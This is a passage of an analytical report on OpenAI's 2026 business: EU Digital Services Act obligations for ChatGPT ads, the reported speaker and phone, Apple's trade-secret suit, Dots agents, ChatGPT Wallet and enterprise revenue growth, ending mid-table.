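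Vermeulen writes in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will then have to include its ad system when it assesses the risks ChatGPT creates, and publish a searchable record of its ads. OpenAI must also tell users who paid for each ad and the main reasons they saw it, according to PPC Land. The act also forbids ads based on profiling when a service is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. OpenAI already excludes users it believes are under 18 from ads.

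Another rule requires very large services to offer recommendations that do not depend on profiling. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules* suggests that OpenAI could comply by letting users switch off memory and use temporary chats. But a single conversation can reveal someone's job, health and politics, and ChatGPT uses all of it to answer. The generic ads raise the same difficulty, because a European who refuses personalization can still get an ad based on what she has just typed, unless OpenAI excludes the subject.

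Vermeulen thinks the EU might later also designate ChatGPT a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, a stricter law for the most powerful technology companies, if OpenAI meets the law's thresholds.

The public record of ads should let outsiders check who advertises and whether OpenAI accepts ads for products it says it refuses. It will not show whether ads influence answers, because it will leave out the conversations above the ads. The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from very large services to study the risks they pose. If researchers obtained enough answers from accounts with and without ads, they could compare the two, which OpenAI has not done publicly.

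## The device: what is announced and what is only reported

OpenAI had not unveiled a device by 6 December 2026, although Lehane had said in January that it was on track to do so in the second half of the year. The company has confirmed that it is developing more than one device and has told a court how early the first could ship. Descriptions of the first device's shape, price and features all come from leaks and unnamed sources.

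### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI valued io at about $6.5 billion when it announced the purchase in May 2025, and it paid in shares. The deal brought in a hardware team with many former Apple engineers, including io co-founder Tang Yew Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Ive kept his design firm, LoveFrom, which took on design work for OpenAI, and did not become an OpenAI employee.

Altman set out much bolder aims in a talk to staff that leaked at the time. According to MacRumors (2025), OpenAI wanted to ship the device by late 2026 and reach 100 million units faster than any company had with a new product. OpenAI did not publicly promise either, and it has already given up the late-2026 target.

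The company has since spoken of several devices. Greg Brockman referred to a "family of devices" in July 2026, and OpenAI used the same phrase in an October court filing, adding that the family was "designed for the AI era". OpenAI did not describe any of the devices in the filing, which is quoted in Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article.

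Pictures of the device in the press are guesses. Punto Informatico's *Il dispositivo OpenAI con i ChatGPT dot, come Meta Muse Charm* warned on 7 December that the design in its illustration was pure fantasy.

### From the pocket to the living room

The first leaks described a small, portable device. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Altman had told staff about an unobtrusive object, aware of its surroundings, that could sit in a pocket or on a desk. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, expected it to be worn around the neck and to enter mass production in 2027, according to *Kuo: Jony Ive's Futuristic OpenAI Device Like a Neck-Worn iPod Shuffle* (2025). By the time Lehane spoke in Davos in January 2026, the rumors were about an ear-worn device, according to heise's *OpenAI: First hardware product "on track"*.

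The Information first reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was developing a home speaker. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) summarizes the report. The speaker would use its camera to learn about its users and their surroundings, and it would recognize faces so that people could approve purchases. According to the report, OpenAI was also developing a lamp and considering glasses.

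Bloomberg added most of the detail on 14 July. Its reporter Mark Gurman described a "mobile, screen-free smart speaker" that would serve as a humanlike companion in the home (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's Chat Robot*). According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026), the speaker would run on a rechargeable battery, so people could carry it from room to room, and some of its parts would move on their own. Horne (2026) adds in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* that it might use personal data, its camera and its sensors to act without being asked. OpenAI reportedly planned to unveil it in 2026 and release it in 2027, though Bloomberg's sources said the dates could change.

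In August, Bloomberg reported that the speaker was doughnut-shaped and about the size of a hockey puck, and would cost $300 to $400, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026). A standard puck is 3 inches across and an inch thick, so this would be a very small speaker for the price.

In his latest report, on 6 December, Gurman wrote that OpenAI would launch the device in 2027 and build it around Dots, the personal agents it launched in September. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026), he compared the device to Meta's Muse Charm, a small gadget that also houses an AI agent. Meta showed the Charm in September and started selling it in some countries around the beginning of December, so in Punto Informatico's view OpenAI now has to catch up.

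| Date | Who reported it | What the device would be | Price | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The Wall Street Journal | An object for a pocket or desk | n/a | Ship by late 2026 |
| May 2025 | Ming-Chi Kuo | A device worn around the neck | n/a | Mass production in 2027 |
| January 2026 | Various leaks | A gadget for the ear | n/a | n/a |
| February 2026 | The Information | A speaker with a camera | $200 to $300 | Early 2027 |
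| July 2026 | Bloomberg | A portable, screenless speaker with moving parts | n/a | Unveiling in 2026, release in 2027 |
| August 2026 | Bloomberg | The same speaker, shaped like a doughnut | $300 to $400 | n/a |
| December 2026 | Bloomberg | The same speaker, built around Dots | n/a | Launch in 2027 |

OpenAI may never have planned a wearable as its first device. In June 2025, Tan told a court that the first product was neither an in-ear device nor a wearable. His statement contradicts the reports of a neck-worn device and of an in-ear device, the latter of which circulated seven months later. Both reports could still be garbled accounts of other products in the "family". The speaker fits the pocket-or-desk description better. A puck would fit on any desk, and a device that monitors its surroundings through a camera matches what Altman told his staff.

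Almost all the articles about the speaker repeat The Information or Bloomberg, so the evidence is narrower than the number of articles suggests. Both newsrooms report a home speaker with a camera and a release in 2027, so those points are fairly solid. Only Bloomberg reports the doughnut shape, the moving parts and the role of Dots. The lack of a screen is a little less certain than it was in July, because 凤凰网's account of the December report mentions animations, and Punto Informatico does not rule out a screen.

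To Siegler, the July report felt "awfully like a coordinated leak". It appeared four days after Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets, and it described a product quite unlike an iPhone. Such a leak would have suited OpenAI, but the timing is the only evidence that the company arranged it. If Siegler is right, the description is more likely to be accurate, though also more flattering.

### The reported phone

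Reports of an OpenAI phone began in April 2026. They concern a separate product from the speaker, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

The most specific reports appeared in China on 19 November. *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer* (Keverenge, 2026) cites a Securities Times report, based on supply-chain sources, that FIH Mobile had won an order to assemble the phone. FIH is a subsidiary of Foxconn, the main assembler of Apple's iPhones. Cailian Press's *OpenAI将进军手机市场 产品最快2027年有望上市* (2026) also named FIH and gave late 2027 or 2028 as the expected date for the phone.

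Kuo expects the phone to have a MediaTek Dimensity 9600 processor and the latest types of memory and storage, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Saját AI-telefont gyárt az OpenAI a Foxconnal* (2026), which also reports that AI agents would replace ordinary apps. Nobody has reported which operating system the phone would use. This matters because a phone based on Android could probably run existing apps from the start, while OpenAI would have to persuade developers to support a system of its own.

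The November reports are firmer than the earlier rumors in that they name a manufacturer and the job it will do. But both rely on unnamed people in the same industry and appeared on the same day, so they may share a source. The reported manufacturer had also just changed. Earlier reports said OpenAI was developing the phone with Luxshare, another Apple supplier, but on 18 November National Business Daily reported that Luxshare had not taken on the assembly, possibly because of how it wanted to use its resources. 凤凰网 cautions that the list of suppliers will remain uncertain until the companies disclose it.

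OpenAI's job listings offer some evidence of a phone. They mention a new generation of AI consumer devices and cover operating systems, cameras and manufacturing. A phone would need all of these, but so would a speaker with a camera. OpenAI is probably working on a phone, but a prototype or even an assembly order doesn't commit it to selling one.

### Apple's lawsuit

Apple sued on 10 July 2026 in federal court in California. It accuses OpenAI of using former Apple employees to obtain confidential information about product design, components, testing, manufacturing and suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) lists the defendants as two OpenAI entities, io Products, Tan and the former iPhone engineer Chang Liu. According to HardverFokusz.hu, Apple says the information leaked through former employees including Ive, but Apple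 did not sue him.

*Apple sues OpenAI for stealing hardware designs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple alleges job candidates brought prototypes to "show and tell" interviews. Apple also alleges that Tan and Liu used its confidential information to learn more from the candidates they interviewed, and that new recruits received advice on avoiding scrutiny when they left Apple. In August, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*, Apple claimed that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, which it called "misappropriation at the organizational level".

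OpenAI denies the allegations. It argues that Apple is presenting "ordinary job interviews" as theft to discourage its staff from leaving for a competitor. On 14 October, OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling the court that a former employee who had gone back to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files about at least one unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts, and had presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. Apple replied that it had found nothing to support the accusation.

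Judge Edward Davila has not decided who is right, but his decisions and remarks in October mostly favored Apple:

- On 13 October he ordered OpenAI to produce some records quickly and allowed Apple to question three individuals and a company representative under oath. He called Apple's concerns about the preservation of some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.
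- At a hearing on 14 October he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's information. He was more doubtful about Apple's request to inspect every device and repository that contained its secrets, which he called a "huge ask".
- Later in October he ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices and tools, as AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports.

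After the judge's remark about an injunction, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continued. It also agreed to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. A company can promise not to use something while denying that it ever did, and doing so may spare it a stricter court order. The promise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has the secrets, although the headline of AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) treats it as a seeming admission. OpenAI had also asked Davila to dismiss the whole case, and that request was still pending in mid-October.

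The injunction Apple requested would bar OpenAI from using particular information, but it would not ban the speaker itself. It would have little effect on OpenAI if its engineers never used any of that information. If they did build Apple's methods into the speaker or its production line, OpenAI might have to redesign parts of it, which could delay the launch. Apple has argued that its secrets could be impossible to recover once a product containing them is on sale. It therefore asked for an early look at the device, according to World IP Review's *Apple presses court to probe OpenAI’s mystery hardware*.

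Siegler asks what Apple could object to in a device designed for voice. The speaker's unusual shape and purpose would help OpenAI if the dispute were about whether it had copied an Apple product. They help much less against claims about testing methods, component technology and suppliers, because a company can use the same knowledge to make either a phone or a speaker.

### The name io and the shipping date

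iyO, a startup developing a computer worn in the ear, had already sued OpenAI over the name io in June 2025 because the two names sound alike. A judge quickly and temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name, and OpenAI took down its announcement of the purchase. Tan ruled out a wearable during this lawsuit.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the court that it would not use "io" to name or market its hardware. The dispute led OpenAI to give up a brand name, but it doesn't seem to threaten the device itself.

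The same filing, dated 9 February, gives the end of February 2027 as the earliest shipping date, though OpenAI did not promise a release in March. Complex's *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Designed by Johnny Ive* reports that the filing came with a declaration from Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, that the company had not yet created any packaging. OpenAI had a legal reason to stress how far away the product was, since a distant launch weakened iyO's request for urgent protection. But a false statement to a court would have been risky, and every later report of a 2027 release fits what OpenAI said.

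### Manufacturers and memory chips

Apple's hold on suppliers is another obstacle, especially for the phone. OpenAI's reported suppliers include Luxshare, Lingyi iTech and AAC Technologies, which all also work for Apple. A supplier with limited factory space has good reason to put an established customer ahead of one that has never sold a device. Luxshare's reported decision about the assembly may be an example.

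Memory chips could also be a problem, because they became scarce and expensive from late 2025 as chipmakers shifted production toward AI data centers. OpenAI contributed to the demand. In October 2025 it announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed for 900,000 wafers of memory a month, a very large share of world output.

The phone is more exposed to this than the speaker because a phone needs a lot of memory to run apps or AI models, while a speaker can leave most of the processing to ChatGPT's servers. OpenAI has not blamed parts for any delay. The speaker's reported price rose from $200–300 in February to $300–400 in August, but the rise could have many other causes, including the moving parts.

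### What went wrong with Humane's AI Pin

Humane, a startup founded by two former Apple employees, tried to sell a device built around AI before OpenAI did. Altman was one of its investors. Its AI Pin clipped onto clothing, answered spoken questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. It went on sale in the United States in 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. The New York Times reported that Humane had about 10,000 orders by that April, compared with the 100,000 it had hoped to sell.

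Reviewers found that Humane's pin ran hot, responded slowly and often gave wrong answers. In June 2024 Humane told customers to stop using the charging case because its battery could catch fire. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of the company's assets for $116 million, and ten days later Humane shut down the service the pins relied on.

Several of these faults came from putting a computer, a projector and a battery into something light enough to wear on a shirt. A speaker that stays at home and charges from the mains avoids most of them:

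| Fault of the AI Pin | Would a home speaker avoid it? |
|---|---|
| The battery ran down within hours | Mostly; it matters only while someone carries the speaker around |
| The pin grew hot on the wearer's chest | Mostly; nobody wears the speaker, though a puck has little room for cooling |
| The projected text was hard to read in sunlight | Yes, but without a screen the speaker has to read long lists aloud |
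| The pin needed its own mobile connection and monthly fee | Probably; it can use home Wi-Fi, though OpenAI could still charge a subscription |
| Answers were slow or wrong | No; this depends on the AI models, which have improved greatly since 2024 |
| The pin stopped working when Humane closed its service | No; the speaker would depend on OpenAI's servers |

Punto Informatico suggests another reason why the AI Pin and the Rabbit R1, a handheld AI device from the same year, failed. Their makers may have expected people to give up their phones, which almost nobody wanted to do. People could use a speaker alongside their current phone, but OpenAI's reported phone would have to replace it, and buyers would need their banking, messaging and maps to work from the first day.

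## What a device could add to OpenAI's business

OpenAI has not said how it expects to make money from its first device. Selling ten million of the reported speakers at $300 each would bring in one-time revenue of $3 billion, about as much as a year of ads at the early-December pace. The device's financial value therefore depends mostly on what owners pay afterwards, most likely through subscriptions.

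### Profit on the sale

The price range in Bloomberg's August report starts at $300. Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making and delivering the product. The last column below shows a year of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month, generously assuming that every buyer is a new subscriber.

| Speakers sold | Sales revenue | Result at a 20% loss | Profit at a 10% margin | Profit at a 37% margin | One year of Plus |
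|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $0.3 billion | −$0.06 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.11 billion | $0.24 billion |
| 10 million | $3 billion | −$0.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 100 million | $30 billion | −$6 billion | $3 billion | $11 billion | $24 billion |

Apple's gross margin on its products is roughly 37%. At that margin, OpenAI would make $111 per speaker and would have to sell about 59 million to earn back the $6.5 billion in shares it paid for io, even ignoring salaries, research and marketing. Gross profit on ten million speakers would equal about 2.5% of this year's expected cash burn.

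Ten million devices would be a very good start for a new kind of product. Apple sold about 13 million iPhones in the first 15 months, while Humane had about 10,000 orders for its pin. The last row of the table is the goal of 100 million that Altman reportedly gave his staff. Amazon announced in January 2019, a little over four years after the first Echo speaker, that sales of devices with its voice assistant, Alexa, had passed 100 million. Many of those devices cost $50 or less.

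### Amazon's losses and Apple's margins

Amazon sold the Echo cheaply because it hoped owners would later spend money through it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which also includes Kindle readers and Fire TV, lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. Many Echo owners used the speaker mainly for things that earned Amazon nothing, such as timers and weather forecasts. The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year.

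Apple makes money when it sells a device and again when the owner uses its services. In its 2025 financial year, it sold $307 billion worth of products at a gross margin of 36.8%, for a gross profit of about $113 billion. Its services, which include app-store commissions, subscriptions and payments from Google, brought in $109 billion at a margin of 75.4%, for a gross profit of about $82 billion. Services made up 26% of Apple's sales but 42% of its gross profit. They earn that much because people use more than two billion Apple devices, an advantage OpenAI would not have for many years.

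OpenAI also has no shop. When an Echo owner ordered something, Amazon made the retail profit, while OpenAI could earn only a fee from another company's sale. But about 100 million people already pay for ChatGPT, whereas Amazon didn't charge for the original Alexa. Amazon now charges $19.99 a month for its improved assistant, Alexa+, but includes it in Prime membership. An OpenAI speaker that needed a separate $20 subscription would have to be clearly better than one with Alexa+.

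### Dots and the subscription

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, on 29 September at its developer conference. A user gives a dot a goal, and it keeps working without needing instructions for each step. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each agent can access more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and has its own cloud computer, which the user can open to watch it work. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

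A new dot can access only its cloud computer. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) says his dot asked for permission whenever a task required another tool. It could also work on his Mac, but only after he had granted access from that Mac, and only on one Mac at a time. When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, but its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, so it can find a mistake in a calendar but can't correct it or email anyone about it. An automatic review has to approve actions that might affect the user's accounts or share information, and a separate monitoring system can stop the dot.

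Bloomberg reports that OpenAI will build the speaker around these agents. If so, the device would give people a reason to subscribe, because Dots are not included in the Free or Go plan. OpenAI extended them to Plus customers worldwide on 2 December, after first launching them on more expensive plans (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). OpenAI could still offer a simpler free service on the speaker. Google already does something similar. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Google charges for a live conversation feature on its new Home speaker, released in June.

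Fifteen months of Plus bring in as much as one $300 speaker. But the $2.4 billion a year in the table assumes ten million new subscribers, and many of the speaker's first buyers will probably already pay for ChatGPT. If a quarter of the buyers were new subscribers, they would add $600 million a year, or $1.8 billion over three years if none of them cancelled. Upgrades could add a similar amount from fewer people. A customer who moves from Plus to the cheapest Pro plan, at $100 a month, pays another $960 a year, so 500,000 upgrades would bring in $480 million. The speaker might also keep some existing subscribers from cancelling, which OpenAI has worried about.

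Agents also cost money to run, and one that looks for tasks all day could use far more compute than answering a few questions in ChatGPT. At launch, OpenAI did not count Dots toward subscribers' usage limits. Voorhees suspected that OpenAI limited each person to one Dot because it feared running out of server capacity. OpenAI could gain subscribers from a popular speaker and still lose money on the heaviest users.

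### Checkout inside ChatGPT

OpenAI's plans included a fee on purchases before they included ads. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy products without leaving ChatGPT, using a payment system it had developed with the payments company Stripe. Merchants owed OpenAI a small fee on each completed sale. Fortune (2025) described the feature as a way to earn money from ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, many of whom paid nothing. According to CBS News, PayPal announced a month later that its wallet would come to ChatGPT in 2026, with cards and bank accounts as alternatives.

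Friar put this business ahead of advertising in her January essay. She wrote that people come to ChatGPT to decide what to buy and where to go, and that helping them act on those decisions creates value for them and OpenAI's partners. But Instant Checkout was in difficulty by then. Only selected merchants took part, and OpenAI "quickly pivoted away" from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). By March OpenAI had introduced a redesigned shopping feature for finding and comparing products, without the checkout step that would have earned the fee.

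The next attempt began on 10 June with a Visa partnership. OpenAI's agents could in principle pay at any of the more than 175 million places that accept Visa cards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, so OpenAI would not have to add shops one at a time. The companies had no product or launch date, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that they did not know exactly what users would see. They also suggested that OpenAI's coding agents might buy computing services for themselves, within limits set by the user.

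### How ChatGPT Wallet works

OpenAI launched the product on 13 November as ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At first, only American adults with a Pro subscription can use it, through their dots.

Suppose the woman who needs a light stroller has a Pro plan. She adds her credit card once, and her dot later finds a stroller for $380. She checks the item, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with her face or fingerprint. This creates a record of what she allowed. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the dot nor the shop has access to her real card details. She keeps the card's rewards and its protection if the stroller is defective. The shop remains responsible for the price, delivery and returns.

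OpenAI expects to relax the approval step. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company's plan to let people "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, categories or time periods. It will then be harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. Jack Forestell of Visa described to Fortune (2026) a case in which the customer and the merchant both did everything correctly but "something happened in the middle". For this reason, Visa is changing its tokens to record more about each purchase.

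Amazon keeps agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced in the week of the launch that it would block them from booking tickets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, adds that other sites may block agents by accident or reject their payments as suspected fraud. OpenAI's agents still start with a wider choice of merchants than Alexa, which could shop only on Amazon, but they can't buy from Amazon itself, the largest online shop in the United States.

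### What a fee could earn

OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. If it introduced one, merchants could pay it, as with Instant Checkout, or card companies could share some of what they already charge. Banks reportedly give Apple about 0.15% of the value of American credit-card purchases made with Apple Pay.

If ten million speaker owners each spent $1,000 a year through their agents, OpenAI would earn the following:

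| Fee | Per owner per year | Ten million owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | $1.50 | $15 million |
| 2% | $20 | $200 million |
| 5% | $50 | $500 million |

At a 2% fee, an owner would have to buy $12,000 of goods a year to earn OpenAI as much as a Plus subscription does. Fees on this scale would usefully add to subscription revenue but could not replace it.

They could even earn less than advertising. On the $380 stroller, a 2% fee is $7.60. In the earlier auction example, the stroller maker paid $2.50 per click. If one click in twenty led to a sale, it would pay OpenAI $50 in advertising for each stroller sold, or about 13% of the price. OpenAI would lose most of that if an agent chose and bought the stroller without showing ads. This is not a problem yet, since everyone with Dots is on a plan without ads, but it would become one if OpenAI offered shopping agents to free users.

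A percentage fee also gives OpenAI an interest in what the agent buys. In one example from the December announcement, a dot notices that a recently bought TV has become $300 cheaper and requests a refund once the owner approves. A subscriber would gladly pay for that help, but a company that earned 2% of each sale would lose $6. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it promised not to favour products that offered it, but it did consider whether a merchant had the feature when ranking several sellers of the same product.

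### What a camera and microphones would add

According to Bloomberg's July report, the speaker would control appliances, play media, respond to messages and become more personal over time by drawing on information such as the owner's emails. Dots can already read emails from the cloud, so the device would mainly add information about what is happening in the room. A camera could show an agent that the dishwasher is leaking, or that nobody is home to receive a delivery. OpenAI would earn nothing directly from this information, but having an agent that can use it might make people less likely to cancel.

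There is little evidence yet that a device would add to OpenAI's business. The closest existing product that Quiroz-Gutierrez identifies is ElliQ, a moving desktop companion that Intuition Robotics has sold since 2022. It starts conversations with older people several times a day and tracks their appointments and health measurements. People who live alone may value this attention more than a busy family would.

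Meta is a closer comparison. It released its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September, three weeks before Dots. Like Dots, Muse works from its own computer in the cloud, but most uses are free, and Meta sells subscriptions to heavier users. At the start of December, Meta began selling the Muse Charm, which it calls the first device made for Muse. The Charm costs $299 and has a two-inch screen, two cameras, a fingerprint sensor and its own mobile connection, so it needs a phone only for the initial setup. So far, Meta sells it only in the United States.

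The Charm's price includes a year of Verizon service. After that, the owner needs a paid plan, whose price Meta has not announced, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget with its own 5G* (2026). Before the launch, The Information's *Meta Bets on $300 Muse Charm to Boost AI Hardware Business* reported that Meta was planning subsidies for users and hoped the Charm would draw people to Muse. This resembles Amazon's approach, and Meta's advertising profits could fund the subsidies for years. OpenAI would find it hard to match them while it is asking investors for more cash.

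Bloomberg's Mark Gurman used a Charm for a week to order food, book a haircut and handle email. He concluded that it added little to Muse's existing watch app (Park, 2026, *Meta Muse Charm*) and called it "version zero of something bigger." Meta is considering larger handheld devices and watches but has not committed to launching any in 2027 (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Eyes Phone-Like Hardware and Revisits Smartwatch Plans*). If Gurman is right, most of the usefulness comes from the agent, which people can reach on devices they already own. OpenAI's speaker would also add little unless its camera, moving parts or place in the home made the agent noticeably better.

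### Less dependence on Apple and Google

Altman has argued that current computers "were designed for a world without AI". OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want its own hardware, since many people use ChatGPT on phones whose software Apple or Google controls.

One of these reasons is Apple's commission on subscriptions bought through iPhone apps, which is 30% in the first year and 15% after that at the standard rate. On a Plus subscription, that is $72 of the first $240 and $36 a year from then on. But courts and regulators have forced Apple to allow other ways to pay in some countries, and OpenAI can already avoid the commission without a speaker by persuading people to subscribe on its website.

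Control over access to users matters more. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, according to documents from the US antitrust case against Google. OpenAI has also been vulnerable to Apple's decisions. Siri began passing some questions to ChatGPT in late 2024, but in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support the next version of Siri.

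A phone maker can also damage an advertising business. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta estimated that this would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. OpenAI now sells ads that depend on linking a click to a later purchase, so similar decisions could hurt its business too.

The reported speaker would reduce this dependence only a little, because its owners would keep their phones, but it could help with payments. People now typically approve a Wallet purchase with the face or fingerprint check on a phone or computer that another company made. The speaker's reported face recognition would let OpenAI complete a sale entirely on its own hardware, and the Charm's fingerprint sensor could let Meta do the same. The reported phone would make OpenAI far more independent, though less so if it ran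 Google's Android.

### Ads in a spoken answer

OpenAI has announced no plan for ads on the device. Altman's public description of it makes them seem unlikely, though it doesn't rule them out. In November 2025 he compared using current devices to walking through Times Square and said he wanted the new one to feel like a quiet cabin by a lake. Amazon has been more open about ads on Alexa. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July 2025 that he saw a role for advertising in longer conversations with the assistant.

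Another obstacle to ads on a speaker is that Dots are available only with subscriptions that exclude ads. A speaker that requires Dots could not carry ads unless OpenAI allowed ads on those subscriptions or brought Dots to the Free or Go tier.

Even then, the ads in ChatGPT would not transfer easily to a device without a screen. On a phone, the ad appears below the answer, and the user can ignore it. A speaker would have to play the ad before, during or after the answer, probably in the same voice that gives the answer. OpenAI could use a different voice for ads and introduce them with the word "sponsored", much as radio stations separate ads from programs. But a 20-word ad takes about eight seconds to say, and the listener can't skim past it. There is also no link to click, so OpenAI would need another way to charge advertisers.

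Listeners can easily confuse a spoken answer with an ad, as Google found in 2017. When some owners of its Home speaker asked about their day, it gave them the weather and their appointments, then told them that Disney's *Beauty and the Beast* was opening in cinemas. Owners took this for an ad. Google said it had not intended it as one, and removed it.

Other people in the room can also hear a spoken ad. If the woman has not yet told her family that she is pregnant, a stroller ad could reveal it. To keep ads from children, OpenAI would also have to know who was listening to a shared speaker. It could avoid much of this trouble by sending the ad to the owner's ChatGPT app, which has room for a label and a link, but then the speaker would only supply information for an ad shown on another company's phone.

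### The camera in the home

People choose what to type into ChatGPT, but a camera that collects information about a household would also record things nobody chose to share, such as who visits, when the family sleeps, what medicines are on the table and whether a couple argues. Guests and children would be in view without having agreed to OpenAI's terms. Because the reported speaker would recognize faces, some of this information could be linked to particular people.

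Meta says the Charm's cameras and microphones turn on only when the owner activates them, and that fingerprint data stays on the device. TechSpot notes that Meta has not said how long it keeps recordings of meetings. OpenAI could not give quite the same assurance for a speaker that offers help without being asked, because its sensors would have to be on before anyone activated them. OpenAI could analyze images on the device and delete them at once, or add a shutter over the lens. Analyzing images on the device would require more powerful and expensive hardware, and closing the shutter would turn off the feature that would distinguish the speaker from an Echo.

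OpenAI has not replied to this objection publicly, since it has not confirmed that the device has a camera. Its existing promises restrict what a dot does, through read-only access and approval screens, and keep conversations from advertisers, but they don't limit what a camera records or how long OpenAI stores it.

Companies have also mishandled this kind of data. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it kept children's Alexa recordings for too long and failed to delete some when parents asked. Its doorbell company, Ring, agreed to pay $5.8 million in a case about employees who watched customers' private videos. A company may also have to keep records it wants to delete. For several months in 2025, a court required OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times.

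## Whether OpenAI's actions in 2026 followed its stated priority

In January, Friar wrote that the opportunity for practical adoption was largest in health, science and enterprise. OpenAI's sales to businesses then grew faster than planned. The company also launched products for patients, hospitals and scientists, but their results are much harder to judge. By March, its executives were telling staff to concentrate on coding and business customers, which left out health and science.

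### Sales to businesses

At the start of the year, about 60% of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses. Friar had expected an even split by the end of 2026, but in mid-August she told shareholders that business revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. In November she said the split was even. She also said that business revenue had doubled since the previous quarter while consumer revenue had grown 20%, as 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*.

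Those growth rates produce an even split. Total revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, so business revenue must have risen from about $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion, and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5.1 billion. Businesses would have supplied 37% of revenue in the second quarter, slightly less than at the start of the year, so the shift came almost entirely over the summer, and any lead in August was probably small.

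Friar credited coding and cybersecurity products, along with assistants such as Dots. Dots can't have contributed much, because OpenAI launched them one day before the quarter ended.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had two million weekly users in March, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI pivots to enterprise and coding, declares war on 'side quests'* (2026). ChatGPT Work is a similar agent for other office tasks. For example, it can prepare a forecast review by finding the latest figures, reconciling the spreadsheets and rebuilding the slides.

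Businesses took up these agents quickly. In data up to March, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *How Organizations Use AI* that ordinary ChatGPT still produced the overwhelming majority of output tokens for OpenAI's enterprise customers. By June, Codex was producing 64% of them, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. An agent working through a long task writes far more than a chatbot answering a question, so the share of work that businesses handed to agents may have changed less than the share of tokens. OpenAI also reports that weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal departments between February and the summer, compared with fivefold in engineering. It gives no starting numbers, and growth that fast usually means there were very few users at first.

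By one measure, the gap that Friar wanted to close grew wider. In January, the top tenth of OpenAI's enterprise customers by usage generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as a typical customer, and by June they generated 8.3 times as many. Typical customers' use had grown to roughly two to three times its level a year earlier, but the heaviest users' had grown far more.

### The contest with Anthropic

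Enterprise use of ChatGPT was flat from October to December 2025, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was spreading through large companies (Forlini, *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, 2026). When Friar announced the focus on practical adoption, businesses mainly saw Anthropic as the practical choice, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* (2026).

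Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue that spring:

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
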